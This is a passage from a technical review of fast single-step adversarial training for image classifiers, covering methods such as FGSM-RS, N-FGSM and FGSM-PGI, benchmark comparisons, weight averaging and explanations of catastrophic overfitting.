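3. Add α · sign(∇ₓL) to δ, with α = 1.25ε, and clip δ to the range from −ε to ε.
4. Run a second forward and backward pass on the new x + δ and update the weights.

A small step often leaves much of the perturbation budget unused, while a large one can make training collapse. With ε at 8 brightness levels, for example, a perturbation value that starts at −6 and moves up by a step of ε ends at only 2. About half of the values reach the edge of the budget with a step of ε, 62.5% with 1.25ε, and all of them with 2ε. Wong and colleagues measured 44.01% robust accuracy with a step of ε and 46.06% with 1.25ε, but training collapsed with 2ε and robust accuracy fell to 0.00%.

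*Fast is better than free* describes FGSM training with a random start (FGSM-RS) as being as effective as PGD training, but the comparison is with an older PGD result of 45.80% robust accuracy on a different network. The paper's own PGD run, which used the same network and faster schedule as FGSM-RS, reached 50.69%. In this fairer comparison, FGSM-RS had 4.6 points lower robust accuracy but trained in 12.2 minutes instead of 68.8.

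The robustness that FGSM training provides is real. Wong and colleagues checked two small networks for handwritten digits with an exact verifier, which can prove that no adversarial example exists within the budget. At ε = 0.1, it certified 96.8% of test images for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. Exact verification is too slow for networks of the size used on CIFAR-10.

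Researchers disagree about why the random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that plain FGSM fails because it changes every value by exactly ε, so the network is never trained on smaller changes. That can't be the whole explanation, because Free adversarial training starts from zero and takes full steps, so its perturbations also consist almost entirely of −ε, 0 and ε.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) gives a geometric explanation instead. A random start makes the average perturbation shorter, and the linear approximation behind a single gradient step is more accurate over short distances. With α = 1.25ε, the root-mean-square change per colour value is about 0.89ε, compared with ε for plain FGSM. The benefit runs out at larger budgets. At ε = 16/255, FGSM-RS reached 22.24% robust accuracy, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD training.

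### More noise and no clipping

de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, went in the opposite direction and made the perturbations longer. Their method, N-FGSM, differs from FGSM-RS in three settings:

| Setting | FGSM-RS | N-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the random noise | −ε to ε | −2ε to 2ε |
| Attack step α | 1.25ε | ε |
| Clipping to the budget | Yes | No |

The noise serves as data augmentation, like cropping or flipping an image, and the attack starts from the noisy image, so the noise doesn't have to fit within the attacker's budget. Clipping the total change to that budget, ε, would also undo much of the attack, whereas without clipping every pixel value gets its full gradient step. Suppose ε is 8 levels, the noise raises a value by 14 and the gradient step raises it by another 8. Clipping the total of 22 gives 8, but clipping the noise alone would also give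 8, so the gradient step has no effect.

N-FGSM changes each colour value by about 1.53ε (root mean square), much more than plain FGSM or FGSM-RS, yet training usually stays stable. This is evidence against the idea that a random start works mainly by making the perturbation smaller. De Jorge and colleagues found that random noise lowers clean accuracy much less than an adversarial change of similar size does, which explains why N-FGSM can use such large perturbations. A longer attack step lowers clean accuracy, so they kept α at ε.

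The default settings worked in most of their experiments, though some large budgets needed more noise or a smaller step. N-FGSM still did worse than ten-step PGD training, and the gap grew with the budget. They describe PGD as needing ten times as much computation, which is true of the attack alone. With the weight update included, PGD takes 11 passes and N-FGSM takes 2, a ratio of 5.5.

### Starting from earlier perturbations

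Random noise is a crude starting point when training has already produced an attack on each image. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, reuse those attacks in FGSM-PGI, which takes one gradient step from a stored perturbation. They tried three sources for it:

- **The previous minibatch.** The perturbation belongs to a different image, but needs almost no storage.
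- **The same image in the previous epoch.** The start is an attack on that very image, computed against slightly older weights.
- **A running combination of the image's gradients from all earlier epochs.** This smooths out differences between epochs.

FGSM-PGI also penalises the squared difference between the network's outputs at the start and end of the step. On CIFAR-10, the third version took 73 minutes to train and reached 49.00% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 265 minutes and 48.68% for PGD training.

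Much of that gain comes from the penalty. Without it, the same version took 51 minutes to train and scored 43.99%. FGSM-RS with the penalty, which uses no stored perturbations, scored 46.80%. The better start also helps. The description "without additional calculation cost" applies only to the start, since the penalty raised training time by 43%.

Storing the perturbations also takes space. One perturbation for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes 50,000 × 3,072 × 4 bytes, or 0.61 GB, and the third version stores two such sets. That roughly accounts for the extra 1.15 GB that Pan and Yao measured for FGSM-PGI over basic FGSM training. For ImageNet's 1.28 million training images at the usual 224 × 224 pixels, one set would take about 770 GB. Jia and colleagues therefore used only the previous-minibatch version on ImageNet.

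*Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) returns to random starts partly because of this memory use. It randomly moves each value up or down by ε/2 before the attack step, and reports comparable robustness with fewer training resources.

### The FastAT Benchmark

All these results come from different networks, schedules and graphics cards, which makes them hard to compare. In the FastAT Benchmark (April 2026), Pan and Yao compare more than twenty methods under one recipe. They train each method three times with different random seeds, for 100 epochs on the same ResNet-18 type of network. They keep the checkpoint that does best against ten-step PGD on held-out images, then test it with AutoAttack.

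Three other methods did well on CIFAR-10. NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images across a whole minibatch. LIET keeps information about the correct label out of the attack. FGSM-RS-CS combines FGSM-RS with a technique from *Fast Adversarial Training with Smooth Convergence* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) designed to stop the loss from changing abruptly between epochs.

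| Method, on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% | 7,027 s | 1.39 GB |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10% | 2,937 s | 1.90 GB |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 2,605 s | 1.40 GB |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.72% | 49.89% | 2,647 s | 2.54 GB |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.54% | 48.64% | 1,824 s | 1.95 GB |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% | 1,941 s | 1.39 GB |
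| Free | 75.20% | 44.34% | 1,979 s | 1.40 GB |
| FGSM-RS | 77.66% | 43.09% | 1,902 s | 1.39 GB |

LIET takes 63% less training time than PGD, with robust accuracy half a point lower and clean accuracy 1.7 points lower. N-FGSM takes 72% less time, but its robust accuracy is 2.7 points lower and its clean accuracy 3.8 points lower. The differences among NuAT, LIET and FGSM-PGI are too small to rank them on three runs. FGSM-RS varied far more, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points under AutoAttack.

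The ranking of the two methods depends on the attack. Under 50-step PGD, LIET scored 55.97% and PGD training 54.17%, so the single-step method would have appeared more robust if PGD had been the only attack tested. Pan and Yao also helped design LIET, so an independent test would be useful.

On CIFAR-100, PGD training and LIET were again close under AutoAttack (26.90% and 26.64%), but LIET's clean accuracy was seven points lower. The order changed more on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes and images of 64 × 64 pixels:

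| Method, on Tiny-ImageNet | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 48.07% | 19.77% | 28,573 s | 4.56 GB |
| NuAT | 26.63% | 10.20% | 15,309 s | 6.58 GB |
| LIET | 44.80% | 19.88% | 11,463 s | 4.61 GB |
| FGSM-PGI | 47.89% | 19.55% | 11,200 s | 18.57 GB |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 43.63% | 18.74% | 10,000 s | 6.64 GB |
| N-FGSM | 47.50% | 18.79% | 8,163 s | 4.56 GB |
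| Free | 36.06% | 13.51% | 8,293 s | 4.57 GB |
| FGSM-RS | 43.91% | 16.33% | 8,129 s | 4.56 GB |

NuAT, the most robust single-step method on CIFAR-10, did worst of these eight on Tiny-ImageNet. Jia and colleagues measured a similar result for it, 10.28%, in 2022, so the poor result is probably not due to a fault in Pan and Yao's implementation. N-FGSM looks better here than on CIFAR-10. It came within one percentage point of PGD training on both accuracies, in 29% of the time and with no extra memory. FGSM-PGI was slightly more robust, but needed more memory than a 16 GB graphics card has. A variant that combines stored perturbations with Zhao and colleagues' technique needed 21.21 GB, the most of any method.

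Even results on Tiny-ImageNet are a limited guide to performance on other images. Teymourian and colleagues trained N-FGSM with ε = 8/255 on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and on PathMNIST, a set of small medical images of tissue. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 15.52% on ImageNet-100 but only 1.90% on PathMNIST, where their own single-step method reached 35.54%. They also tried to tune the older methods for PathMNIST, but found no settings that worked well there without hurting results elsewhere. Factors other than image size evidently matter too, so a buyer should run a short trial on the intended images before choosing a method from a CIFAR-10 table.

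The benchmark also leaves out large networks, which usually gain more from adversarial training. It does not include the time for an undefended training run, so the overhead over plain training is unknown. Pan and Yao have released their code, but their paper does not state the perturbation budget, the number of PGD training steps or the graphics card.

### Weight averaging and robust overfitting

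The benchmark lists PGD training twice. One entry has weight averaging and the other, it seems, does not:

| Dataset | Clean, without → with | AutoAttack, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.35% → 82.36% | 44.33% → 50.49% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.11% → 57.62% | 21.44% → 26.90% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 51.37% → 48.07% | 17.04% → 19.77% |

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network's weights and moves it slightly towards the current weights after every update:

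θ_avg ← 0.9995 · θ_avg + 0.0005 · θ

The averaged copy of the weights mostly reflects the last 2,000 updates, about five epochs on CIFAR-10. Training continues on the ordinary weights, and the defender deploys the average. Averaging adds a little arithmetic per weight but no forward or backward passes. It increased PGD training time on CIFAR-10 by 1% and did not change the time needed to classify an image.

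Pan and Yao say they applied weight averaging to every method, but they list PGD both with and without it. The plain PGD entry is probably the only exception. It used the least memory of any method on all three datasets, as expected if it alone kept no second copy of the weights. If so, PGD with averaging is the right baseline for the single-step methods. N-FGSM scores more than three points higher than plain PGD on CIFAR-10, but the averaging probably accounts for that lead.

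A gain of six points for 1% more time probably won't be repeated elsewhere. Jia and colleagues got 48.68% from PGD training on the same type of network, and You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, got 48.33%. Neither group mentions averaging. Compared with those runs, 50.49% is an improvement of about two points. The benchmark's plain PGD entry may be weak because of its training schedule.

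Averaging is useful partly because adversarial training tends to overfit. In robust overfitting, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images while it falls on the test images. Robust overfitting develops gradually and affects multi-step training too, whereas catastrophic overfitting is a sudden collapse that mainly affects single-step training. In Jia and colleagues' PGD run on Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack accuracy fell from 16.00% at the best checkpoint to 12.84% after the last epoch. Clean accuracy rose from 43.60% to 45.28% over the same period, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the loss of robustness.

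The usual remedy is early stopping, keeping the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on held-out images. Attacking 1,000 images with ten-step PGD and classifying the results adds 11,000 image passes per check, about a tenth of a single-step epoch on CIFAR-10. A shorter schedule also helps, and it saves compute. When de Jorge and colleagues trained N-FGSM for longer, they saw robust overfitting, and their 30-epoch schedule did almost as well as the best checkpoint from the long run.

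### The quadratic upper bound loss

You and Lee left the attack alone and changed the loss that the network minimises on the attacked image. Their paper appeared at a conference in 2025 and as a preprint in January 2026. Let z be the network's scores on the clean image, z′ its scores on the attacked image, p the probabilities on the clean image and y a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The cross-entropy loss L then satisfies

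L(z′) ≤ L(z) + (z′ − z) · (p − y) + ¼ ‖z′ − z‖²

The first two terms on the right are the linear estimate of the attacked loss, starting from the clean scores. The last term bounds how far the loss can curve away from that estimate. Its coefficient is ¼ because cross-entropy's curvature with respect to the scores is at most ½, and a second-order expansion multiplies the curvature by another ½.

Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a score of 2 and the wrong class 0, and the attack changes both scores to 1. The clean loss is 0.127, the second term is 0.238 and the third is 0.5, so the bound is 0.865, compared with an actual attacked loss of 0.693. Minimising the bound lowers the clean loss and also trains the network to keep its scores unchanged under attack.

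You and Lee tested the bound throughout training and in a version that shifts gradually back to the ordinary loss. With the bound throughout, the CIFAR-10 results were:

| Method | Clean, before → after | AutoAttack, before → after | Hours, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 81.21% → 80.76% | 45.17% → 47.00% | 0.58 → 0.70 |
| FGSM-PGI | 81.48% → 80.45% | 48.41% → 48.35% | 0.89 → 1.19 |
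| FGSM-RS | 84.32% → 71.13% | 43.34% → 38.48% | 0.86 → 1.16 |
| PGD, ten steps | 81.53% → 80.24% | 48.33% → 49.91% | 2.34 → 2.64 |

The bound is a good addition to N-FGSM, which gained 1.8 points with about seven more minutes of training. FGSM-PGI gained nothing, probably because it already penalises changes in the network's outputs. FGSM-RS got worse on both accuracies. You and Lee attribute this drop to poor adversarial examples, which is consistent with the mathematics, because the inequality bounds the loss only at the perturbation the attack found and not at any stronger one elsewhere in the budget.

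The gradual version lowered PGD training's robustness to 49.02% but raised its clean accuracy to 82.78%, above the original. For N-FGSM, the gradual version had the same clean accuracy as the full bound and slightly less robustness.

These times also show why a shared codebase matters. FGSM-RS and N-FGSM need the same number of passes, and Pan and Yao timed them within 2% of each other. You and Lee report that FGSM-RS took almost 50% longer than N-FGSM, which must be due to something other than the number of attack steps.

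### Results on ImageNet

Four of these studies trained a ResNet-50 on full ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. With ε = 4/255, they reported:

| Study | Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | FGSM-RS | 55.45% | 30.18% | 12.1 |
| Wong and colleagues | Free, four replays | 60.42% | 31.08% | 52.2 |
| Jia and colleagues | FGSM-RS | 63.65% | 32.66% | 44.5 |
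| Jia and colleagues | FGSM-PGI, previous minibatch | 64.32% | 34.93% | 63.7 |
| Jia and colleagues | Free, four replays | 63.42% | 33.08% | 127.7 |
| de Jorge and colleagues | FGSM-RS | 50.81% | 25.12% | not given |
| de Jorge and colleagues | N-FGSM | 47.56% | 26.28% | not given |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Free, four replays | 60.21% | 31.82% | 50.3 |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Two-step PGD | 64.13% | 36.32% | 173.9 |

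Training times are comparable only within a study, since each team used different graphics cards. Accuracy is also hard to compare across studies. The three robust accuracies reported for FGSM-RS range from 25.12% to 32.66%, and this 7.54-point range is larger than the gap between any two single-step methods within one study. The training recipe therefore mattered more than the choice of single-step method. Wong and colleagues trained for 15 epochs, starting with small images and moving to larger ones, while Jia and colleagues trained for 90.

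On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, N-FGSM's robust accuracy was about one point higher than FGSM-RS's, but its clean accuracy was 3.3 points lower. At ε = 2/255, plain FGSM, which adds no noise, did slightly better than N-FGSM on both clean accuracy (54.72% against 54.39%) and robust accuracy (38.21% against 38.07%). The noise becomes necessary at larger budgets. At ε = 6/255, plain FGSM's robust accuracy collapsed to 0.08%, while N-FGSM's was 17.12%.

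All these robust accuracies were measured with PGD attacks, so AutoAttack would probably give lower ones. None of the four studies included seven- or ten-step PGD training on ImageNet with the same recipe, so the full loss of robustness from using a single step is unknown at this scale. Shafahi and colleagues' comparison suggests that the loss is substantial, because two-step PGD training was 4.5 points more robust than Free adversarial training, though it took about 3.5 times as long. They nearly closed the gap by using Free adversarial training on a larger network, ResNet-152, which reached 35.99%. The ResNet-152 took about 2.4 times as long to train as the ResNet-50, which is still faster than two-step PGD training, but the larger network adds overhead at inference.

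## Catastrophic overfitting: when single-step training collapses

In single-step training, a network can appear to train normally for twenty epochs and then lose almost all its robustness in the next. This failure is called catastrophic overfitting. It doesn't show up in the training loss because the network still resists the one-step attack used in training. A random start makes catastrophic overfitting less common but doesn't rule it out. When Teymourian and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with FGSM-RS, a small network scored 42.48% under AutoAttack and a much wider one scored 0.00%.

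### What the training log shows

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained CIFAR-10 networks on plain FGSM examples with ε at 8/255. In one run, accuracy under ten-step PGD (PGD-10) fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 with all three random seeds. Saving the weights more often showed that the fall took only 75 minibatches, about a fifth of an epoch. Two checkpoints 100 minibatches apart show what changed:

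| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| PGD-10 accuracy | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

A cosine of 1 means that the two attacks change the image in the same direction, and 0 means that their directions are unrelated.

FGSM accuracy jumps at the same time, often above clean accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, Teymourian and colleagues' FGSM-trained networks classified 88.21% of FGSM images correctly but only 36.61% of clean ones. Clean accuracy is a poor guide because it can rise or fall. It rose in Pan's run, but on the tissue images of PathMNIST it was 36.54% after FGSM training, compared with 88.20% for an undefended network.

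Pan counts a collapse when PGD-10 accuracy drops more than 30 points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three, while FGSM accuracy stays above 30%. The FGSM condition excludes runs in which training has failed altogether. The 30-point rule suits CIFAR-10 but can't work on Tiny-ImageNet, where single-step methods often reach only about 20% under PGD-10. A drop to half the best PGD-10 accuracy so far would be a criterion that transfers better across datasets.

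### Catching a collapse

The most practical check is to run PGD-10 on held-out images after every epoch. Early stopping already requires this, so teams that use it need no extra computation. Teams that only want to detect collapse can use 200 images, which adds about 2% to the computation in a single-step epoch on CIFAR-10. The sampling error is then about 3.5 percentage points, far smaller than a fall in robust accuracy from 45% to nearly zero.

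Testing with fewer attack steps saves computation but can miss the collapse. Pan found that a collapsed network still had 86% accuracy under a three-step PGD attack with steps of 2/255. The gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy isn't a dependable warning either, because gaps of 15 points also occur in healthy runs.

Teymourian and colleagues offer an earlier warning called PertAlign, the cosine between the input gradient at the start of the attack step and the input gradient at the attacked image. Training already computes the first gradient, and extending the weight update's backward pass to the pixels gives the second. In one FGSM run, PertAlign began to drop around minibatch 3,775, about 50 minibatches before the FGSM and PGD accuracies visibly separated. Pan saw a similar cosine decline over the 200 to 300 minibatches before the collapse. The warning comes less than an epoch ahead, so a team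 has to log the cosine within each epoch to benefit from it.

Both kinds of check can miss a failure, so a final AutoAttack run is still necessary. One of Pan's runs ended with 59.2% accuracy under PGD-10 on the validation images and a normal cosine, but only 25.6% accuracy under 50-step PGD on the test images. Pan attributes the gap to memorisation of the validation distribution. The attacks also differed in length, so ten steps may have been too few. Clean accuracy had risen to 92.6%, close to that of an undefended network, which should have raised suspicion.

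Training with several seeds gives a better estimate of how often a method fails, but a few successful runs are weak evidence that it is reliable. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 53%. Bringing that limit below 10% would take 29 such runs. Each extra run also reduces the compute saved relative to PGD training, so a buyer who has settled on a method should focus on monitoring the run that will be deployed.

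Going back to the last good checkpoint recovers some robustness but leaves the network undertrained. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, measured this on CIFAR-10 with ε = 16/255. The best checkpoint of an FGSM-RS run that later collapsed had 54.69% clean accuracy and 12.63% accuracy under AutoAttack. When they prevented the collapse, the best checkpoint reached 74.33% clean accuracy and 15.72% under AutoAttack.

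### How the attack step comes to miss

One gradient step is a good attack only where the loss is nearly linear in the input over the length of the step. Single-step training lowers the loss only at the end of the step. The network can achieve this by becoming robust along the whole path, but it can also learn a loss that rises and then falls again before the step ends.

Suppose a two-class network classifies one image, and the attack changes each pixel by up to eight brightness levels in the FGSM direction. The network misclassifies the image when the loss exceeds 0.69, because the correct class then has a probability below one half.

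| Levels moved | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, linear | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Loss, bent | 0.40 | 0.96 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0.24 |

The bent curve is 0.40 + 0.38t − 0.05t², where t is the number of levels moved. If the curve kept its initial slope of 0.38, the loss at eight levels would be 3.44. The actual loss there is 0.24, lower than the unaltered image's 0.40, so FGSM steps past the peak and fails. PGD, with steps of two levels, reaches 4, where the slope is negative, and steps back to 2. The network misclassifies the image at both points.

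Training on images perturbed by eight levels does not flatten the hump in the loss. The attacked image is now easier to classify than the original, so the network is in effect training on unattacked data. This probably explains why clean accuracy can rise.

Teymourian and colleagues found this pattern in real CIFAR-10 networks by varying the budget of the test attack. They had trained both networks below with ε at 8/255:

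| Test budget | FGSM-trained: FGSM | FGSM-trained: PGD | PGD-trained: FGSM | PGD-trained: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.17% | 0.19% | 70.87% | 70.50% |
| 5/255 | 91.33% | 0.04% | 64.14% | 63.10% |
| 9/255 | 58.07% | 0.04% | 50.86% | 45.94% |
| 13/255 | 49.33% | 0.07% | 40.66% | 30.32% |

A step of 3/255 fools the collapsed network much more often than a step of 5/255. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting and attribute it to training steps that vary too little in size and direction. Running FGSM at several step sizes is therefore an easy way to check a trained network for this problem.

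### Competing explanations

FGSM fails to find adversarial examples because the loss surface is curved. Researchers disagree about why training produces this curvature and why further training doesn't remove it.

**Loss of gradient alignment.** *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* tied the collapse to gradients that point in different directions at nearby inputs. The log of Teymourian and colleagues is consistent with this, since gradient alignment dropped at the same time as PertAlign, before robust accuracy fell. But misaligned gradients are another way of describing a bent loss, so they don't explain why the loss bends.

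**Abnormal adversarial examples** are attacked images whose loss is lower than before the attack step, like the image at eight levels in the table. Training on them may make the loss even more curved, which could worsen a collapse. In the same log, however, their share rose only after the FGSM and PGD accuracies had diverged, so they probably don't start the collapse.

**Label information in the perturbation.** FGSM computes its step from the loss on the correct label, so the perturbation depends on that label. A network could learn to infer the label from the perturbation instead of recognising the object. The Tiny-ImageNet result is strong evidence that something like this happens, since a perturbation without label information could hardly raise accuracy from 36.61% to 88.21%. LIET, a 2025 method based on this idea, removes label information during training. Its AutoAttack scores varied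 little between runs on all three datasets that Pan and Yao used, but they class it as a hybrid method, so its success can't be attributed to that change alone.

An attacker plants a backdoor by adding a marker to some training images, so that the network later responds to the marker instead of the object. Zhao and colleagues argue that FGSM perturbations come to act as weak markers of this kind, one for each class. To test this, they kept a running average of each class's perturbations and added a penalty that pushes individual perturbations away from it. With ε at 16/255, the penalty raised the final AutoAttack accuracy of FGSM-RS from 0.00% to 14.76%.

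The result supports the idea only weakly, because penalties with quite different rationales also prevent collapse. Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with the idea. Strong class markers should have kept the patterns for different classes distinct, but the patterns were easy to tell apart before the collapse and overlapped afterwards. Zhao and colleagues argue that the markers make up only a small part of each pattern.

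**Forgotten cross-class features.** Some features help to identify more than one class, as wheels do for cars and trucks. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, measured how similar the features behind each class's score are and added up the positive similarities between classes. In PGD training, this total fell from 25.6 at the most robust checkpoint to 9.0 at the end, after gradual robust overfitting. In single-step training, it fell to 2.1 after the collapse.

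This is only a correlation. Wei and colleagues also found low totals in networks trained without attacks, so the drop may occur because a collapsed network is in effect training on clean images.

**Weight drift.** Pan asks why training doesn't repair the damage. He compared the training weights with their running average, the same kind of average that Pan and Yao use against robust overfitting. The average kept 44% to 46% PGD-10 accuracy while the training weights collapsed. He then moved in a straight line from the average to the training weights, recomputing the attack at each point:

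w(a) = w_avg + a · (w − w_avg), with a running from 0 to 1

The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along every such path. On the six paths measured after the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value. Minimising the training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back.

A flat training loss explains why the damage persists, but not what causes it. Pan suggests that random noise in the weight updates makes the weights drift. But he also finds that in plain FGSM training the drift has a consistent direction and eventually shifts the weight average too, which noise alone would not do.

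Most of these accounts are compatible. Gradient misalignment and abnormal examples both measure the curvature of the loss, and leaked label information lets the network exploit that curvature. The backdoor account resembles the label account but adds that images of a class share a pattern. Such a shortcut could also push the network steadily toward collapse, which Pan's noise can't do, and the flat training loss would explain why the network stays collapsed.

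There is more disagreement about where the damage is in the network. Zhao and colleagues found unusually large weights in collapsed networks and suspect that these carry the shortcut. Pan restored the most-changed layers to their earlier values, but PGD-10 accuracy rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. He concludes that the damage is spread throughout the network. Both could be right if the large weights are scattered over many layers, but nobody seems to have tested both explanations on the same network.

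### Penalties on a bent loss

GradAlign, from *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, adds a penalty for misaligned gradients to the training loss:

λ · [1 − cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η))], with η random between −ε and ε

On the bent curve above, the slope is +0.38 at the start and −0.42 at eight levels. If the random point landed at eight levels, the cosine would be −1 and the bracket would equal 2. On the straight line, the bracket is 0 everywhere.

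GradAlign is slow because its penalty is made of gradients, so updating the weights requires differentiating through a gradient calculation. Pan and Yao timed it at 5,612 seconds on CIFAR-10, 2.9 times as long as N-FGSM and 80% as long as PGD training with weight averaging. Its robust accuracy was only 0.2 points above N-FGSM's.

ELLE avoids differentiating through gradients by checking linearity with loss values alone. It picks two random points x_a and x_b within the budget and a point x_c between them, a fraction r of the way from x_a to x_b. The penalty is

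λ · [L(x_c) − (1 − r) · L(x_a) − r · L(x_b)]²

With x_a at zero levels, x_b at eight and x_c halfway between them, the bent curve gives 1.12 − 0.32 = 0.80, which is 0.64 when squared. The straight line gives zero. ELLE needs three extra forward passes.

Abnormal-example regularisation (AAER) acts only on images whose loss falls during the attack step. If n of the m images in a minibatch are abnormal, it adds

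(n/m) · [1.5 · A + 0.15 · max(B − C, 0)]

where A is the average fall in loss for the abnormal images. B and C are the average squared changes in the network's outputs during the step, for abnormal and normal images respectively. All these values come from passes that training already makes. N-AAER, the version built on N-FGSM, is therefore the cheapest of the three.

| Method | Time, CIFAR-10 | Memory, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack, Tiny-ImageNet |
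|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 5,612 s | 2.01 GB | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 25.37 ± 0.14% | 17.87 ± 0.19% |
| ELLE | 2,943 s | 2.50 GB | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 21.21 ± 2.37% | 18.81 ± 0.21% |
| N-AAER | 1,864 s | 1.39 GB | 47.38 ± 0.18% | 22.74 ± 1.17% | 8.74 ± 11.65% |

These results are for ε = 8/255 and three seeds. ELLE's CIFAR-10 figures are consistent with two runs near 47% and one near 3%, so the average includes a failed run. N-AAER must also have failed at least once on Tiny-ImageNet.

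GradAlign does worse on other data and at larger budgets. On CIFAR-10 with ε at 16/255, it collapsed in all three runs by Zhao and colleagues. On PathMNIST at 8/255, Teymourian and colleagues tried five penalty strengths, and accuracy under PGD-10 never exceeded 8.65%. GradAlign can also fail at small budgets, as it did with one network on TissueMNIST, a set of greyscale kidney-cell images, with ε at 3/255.

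ELLE did much better on PathMNIST, with 34.60% accuracy under AutoAttack on a small network. But the best penalty strength, λ, can differ between datasets. Raising λ from 1,000 to 16,000 increased PGD-10 accuracy on PathMNIST from 40.52% to 44.21% but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 45.10% to 40.70%. On wide networks, the penalty sometimes grew so large that the arithmetic overflowed and training broke down.

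AAER added little to N-FGSM in the same tests. The two methods scored 43.96% and 43.95% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a small network, and adding the penalty did not improve N-FGSM's poor result on PathMNIST. On TissueMNIST with small networks, their results agreed almost to the second decimal place, probably because no abnormal examples appeared and the penalty stayed at zero. Abnormal examples also appeared late in the training log, so a penalty triggered only by them may take effect too late.

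### Adapting the step

A shorter step might land on the hump that a fixed step overshoots. ATAS gives each image its own step size, which shrinks as that image's recent gradients grow. The method must store information about the whole training set, and Teymourian and colleagues could not fit it in their graphics card's memory for Tiny-ImageNet.

Their own method, SORA (June 2026), estimates where the hump is. On a quadratic curve the slope changes at a constant rate, so two slopes are enough to locate the peak. In the example, the slope goes from 0.38 to −0.42 over eight levels, which puts the peak at 8 / (1 + 0.42/0.38) = 3.8 levels. SORA does the same for a whole image:

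v = sign(g) · g′ / ‖g‖₁

α* = min(2ε, 0.02 / (1 − v))

Here g and g′ are the input gradients before and after the attack step, and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. If the loss is linear, v = 1 and the step size is 2ε. SORA averages v over recent minibatches and uses the result for the next one, so it needs no extra passes through the network. It also moves each colour value by a random amount between 0 and α*, which keeps the network from adapting to a single step size.

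With ε at 8/255, the step shrinks only when v falls below 0.68. On CIFAR-10, v almost never fell that low after the first few minibatches, so SORA was effectively N-FGSM with different randomness. SORA used its adaptive step size more on PathMNIST, where removing it cut PGD-10 accuracy from 45.56% to 17.23%.

Teymourian and colleagues also trained at four budgets on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then PGD-10 accuracy:

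| Budget | ATAS | N-FGSM | SORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 90.63% / 61.53% | 87.40% / 66.44% | 87.85% / 66.86% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% / 41.91% | 79.05% / 48.73% | 79.90% / 48.64% |
| 12/255 | 86.89% / 12.08% | 69.36% / 37.54% | 72.18% / 37.32% |
| 16/255 | 83.89% / 8.86% | 61.20% / 29.23% | 67.66% / 27.12% |

ATAS keeps high clean accuracy but loses most of its robustness at perturbation budgets of 12/255 and above. SORA remains robust at all four budgets. Its advantage over N-FGSM is higher clean accuracy, but at 16/255 it is two points less robust.

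SORA's largest lead, on PathMNIST, should be discounted somewhat because Teymourian and colleagues chose two of its settings on that dataset. Changing the constant from 0.02 to 0.05 there cut PGD-10 accuracy from 45.56% to 19.90%. On TissueMNIST, which they did not use for tuning, SORA scored 47.06% under AutoAttack on a small network, slightly below N-FGSM's 48.15%. It also trailed N-FGSM on Tiny-ImageNet with a wide network, scoring 14.31% against 16.58%.

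### Correcting the weights

Zhao and colleagues penalise weights that lie far from their layer's average size. The penalty stays small until the distance approaches ten times that average, then grows exponentially. Computing it requires no passes through the network, and adding it to ordinary training raised the running time only from 15.4 to 15.5 minutes. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, it kept FGSM-RS stable in all three runs, and final accuracy under AutoAttack was 15.70%. NuAT also stayed stable and scored 18.06%. The same FGSM-RS networks scored 36.21% under PGD-10, so ten steps are too few to measure robustness at this perturbation size, even if they can reveal a collapse.

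They also tried one epoch of training on clean images after a collapse. This restored robustness when they updated all the weights, but the collapse tended to come back.

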